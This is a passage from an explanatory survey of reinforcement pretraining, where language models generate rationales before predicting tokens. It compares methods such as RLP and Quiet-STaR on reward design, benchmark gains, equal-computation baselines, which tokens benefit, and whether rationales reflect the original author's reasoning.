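On the hardest test tokens, ordinary prediction was correct 20.4% of the time, and the trained model was correct 23.8% of the time when it wrote a rationale. Before this training, writing a rationale lowered accuracy to 1.4%, probably because the model had learned to solve problems rather than predict how a page continues. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 68.9% before the training to 71.1% after, using reasoning both times.

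Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used the gain over a prediction made without a rationale as the reward:

r = log p(x|z) − log p̄(x)

Here x is a single token, and p̄(x) is the probability that a running average of the model's recent versions assigns to it without a rationale. If that probability is 2%, the rewards for the three rationales in the example are 3.8, −0.7 and 0. The average reward over many texts equals the reduction in cross-entropy.

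This objective is also a lower bound on the improvement. It corresponds to the variational bound with q equal to p(z), which makes the penalty zero. In the example, the average log-probability after a rationale corresponds to a probability of 3.5%, far below the true 19.3%, because rationales that make the real text very unlikely sharply lower the average. Training therefore favours reliable rationales over ones that help only occasionally.

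For each chosen token, the model writes 16 rationales, and training strengthens those whose reward is above the group's average. By the published formulas, the direct prediction gives the reward a clear meaning but doesn't affect which rationales training strengthens, because it is the same for all 16 and cancels out in the comparison. In that respect the method is close to Quiet-STaR, with two large differences: the rationales can be 2,048 tokens long, and the model writes them for only one randomly chosen token per document.

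The effect of training depended on how long the rationales could be. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained, averaged 34.0% on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. Training with rationales of up to 2,048 tokens raised the average to 42.2%, but training with a 64-token limit lowered it to 11.5%.

*LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pretraining to looped transformers, which can do the extra computation without writing a rationale.

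### Equal computation and later training

Generating rationales takes so much computation that a fair comparison should let the model trained without them spend the same amount on more text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their estimate of the computation counts both the tokens the model generated and those it read.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Average score |
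|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Ordinary prediction | 170 million | 35.0 |
| Ordinary prediction with equal computation | 6 billion | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4 |

The model trained on rationales still led by more than five points, although the other was trained on 35 times as much text. No stronger model wrote the rationales, so this is the best evidence that a model can gain something by reasoning about text that it doesn't gain by training on more of it. The text in this test came from a collection made for teaching reasoning, but the average was 42.1% with question-and-answer pages from the web, so the method doesn't depend on specially prepared material.

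The comparison by Dong and colleagues is much weaker. Ordinary training on the same competition problems lowered their starting model's score on a set of mathematical questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, while reinforcement pretraining raised it to 56.3%. The drop shows that ordinary training damaged a finished reasoning model, but it doesn't show what the same computation could have achieved if used better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two reinforcement methods on a pretrained model, with equal numbers of rewarded tokens. Their graded reward gave an average of 42.9%, and the simple test gave 35.7%.

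Some of the gains shrink once the models receive the usual later training. RLP raised the average score of an Nvidia model with 12 billion parameters from 42.8% to 61.3%. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the version with RLP scored 68.1% and the version without it 65.3%. The gap fell from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training produces most of the initial improvement even without RLP.

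Part of the improvement may come from answering in the expected form. An early version of the Nvidia model scored 11.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, and practice at reasoning and then continuing a text could fix that without making the model better at the subjects tested.

### Which tokens benefit

Most words don't need a rationale. After "the person is run-", the ending "ing" is almost certain, so reasoning can't improve the prediction much. Zelikman and colleagues found that Quiet-STaR did little to improve prediction of the average token. The gains were concentrated on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. In one case, the next part of the text explained how to make magnesium nitride. The model generated a rationale that included the fact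 that the reaction starts with magnesium, which made it easier to predict that the next words would be about heating the metal.

Zelikman and colleagues note that these are often places where the model has to recall something relevant, so the result fits the second view. But they also point out that a perfect predictor would gain nothing from rationales.

Dong and colleagues found more even gains across difficulty levels. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on their easy set, 4.1 on the medium set and 3.3 on the hard set. However, even the easy set left out the most predictable tokens, and the gain relative to starting accuracy was about twice as large on the hard set as on the easy one.

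### Useful rationales and the author's own reasoning

All these rewards depend only on how a rationale affects a prediction, so a rationale can earn a high reward even if the author didn't reason that way. If a rationale that tries small numbers also gave the real factor of n⁴ + 4 a probability of 90%, it would earn the same reward as one that uses the difference of two squares. Even an exact q(z|x) would describe only the rationales that help a particular model produce the text.

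Some useful rationales have nothing to do with the author's reasoning. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model is predicting what follows the words "go over some" in a lesson on the length of vectors. Its rationale lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as words that often come next in lessons, and discusses how the page formats its headings. This is sensible reasoning about the page, but the lesson's author was presumably thinking about vectors. In a Quiet-STaR example, the text says that the first part of a proof tends to be the "trickiest" for students. The rationale generated just before that word includes the phrase "the more difficult", which is closer to a draft of the sentence than to a reason for it.

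A writer who can already see where the text is going has little reason to include failed attempts in a rationale. GPT-4o-mini's additions to web pages supplied missing steps, but they were tidy explanations that led straight to the next passage. A model trained by reinforcement learning does write failed attempts, though training makes those attempts less likely.
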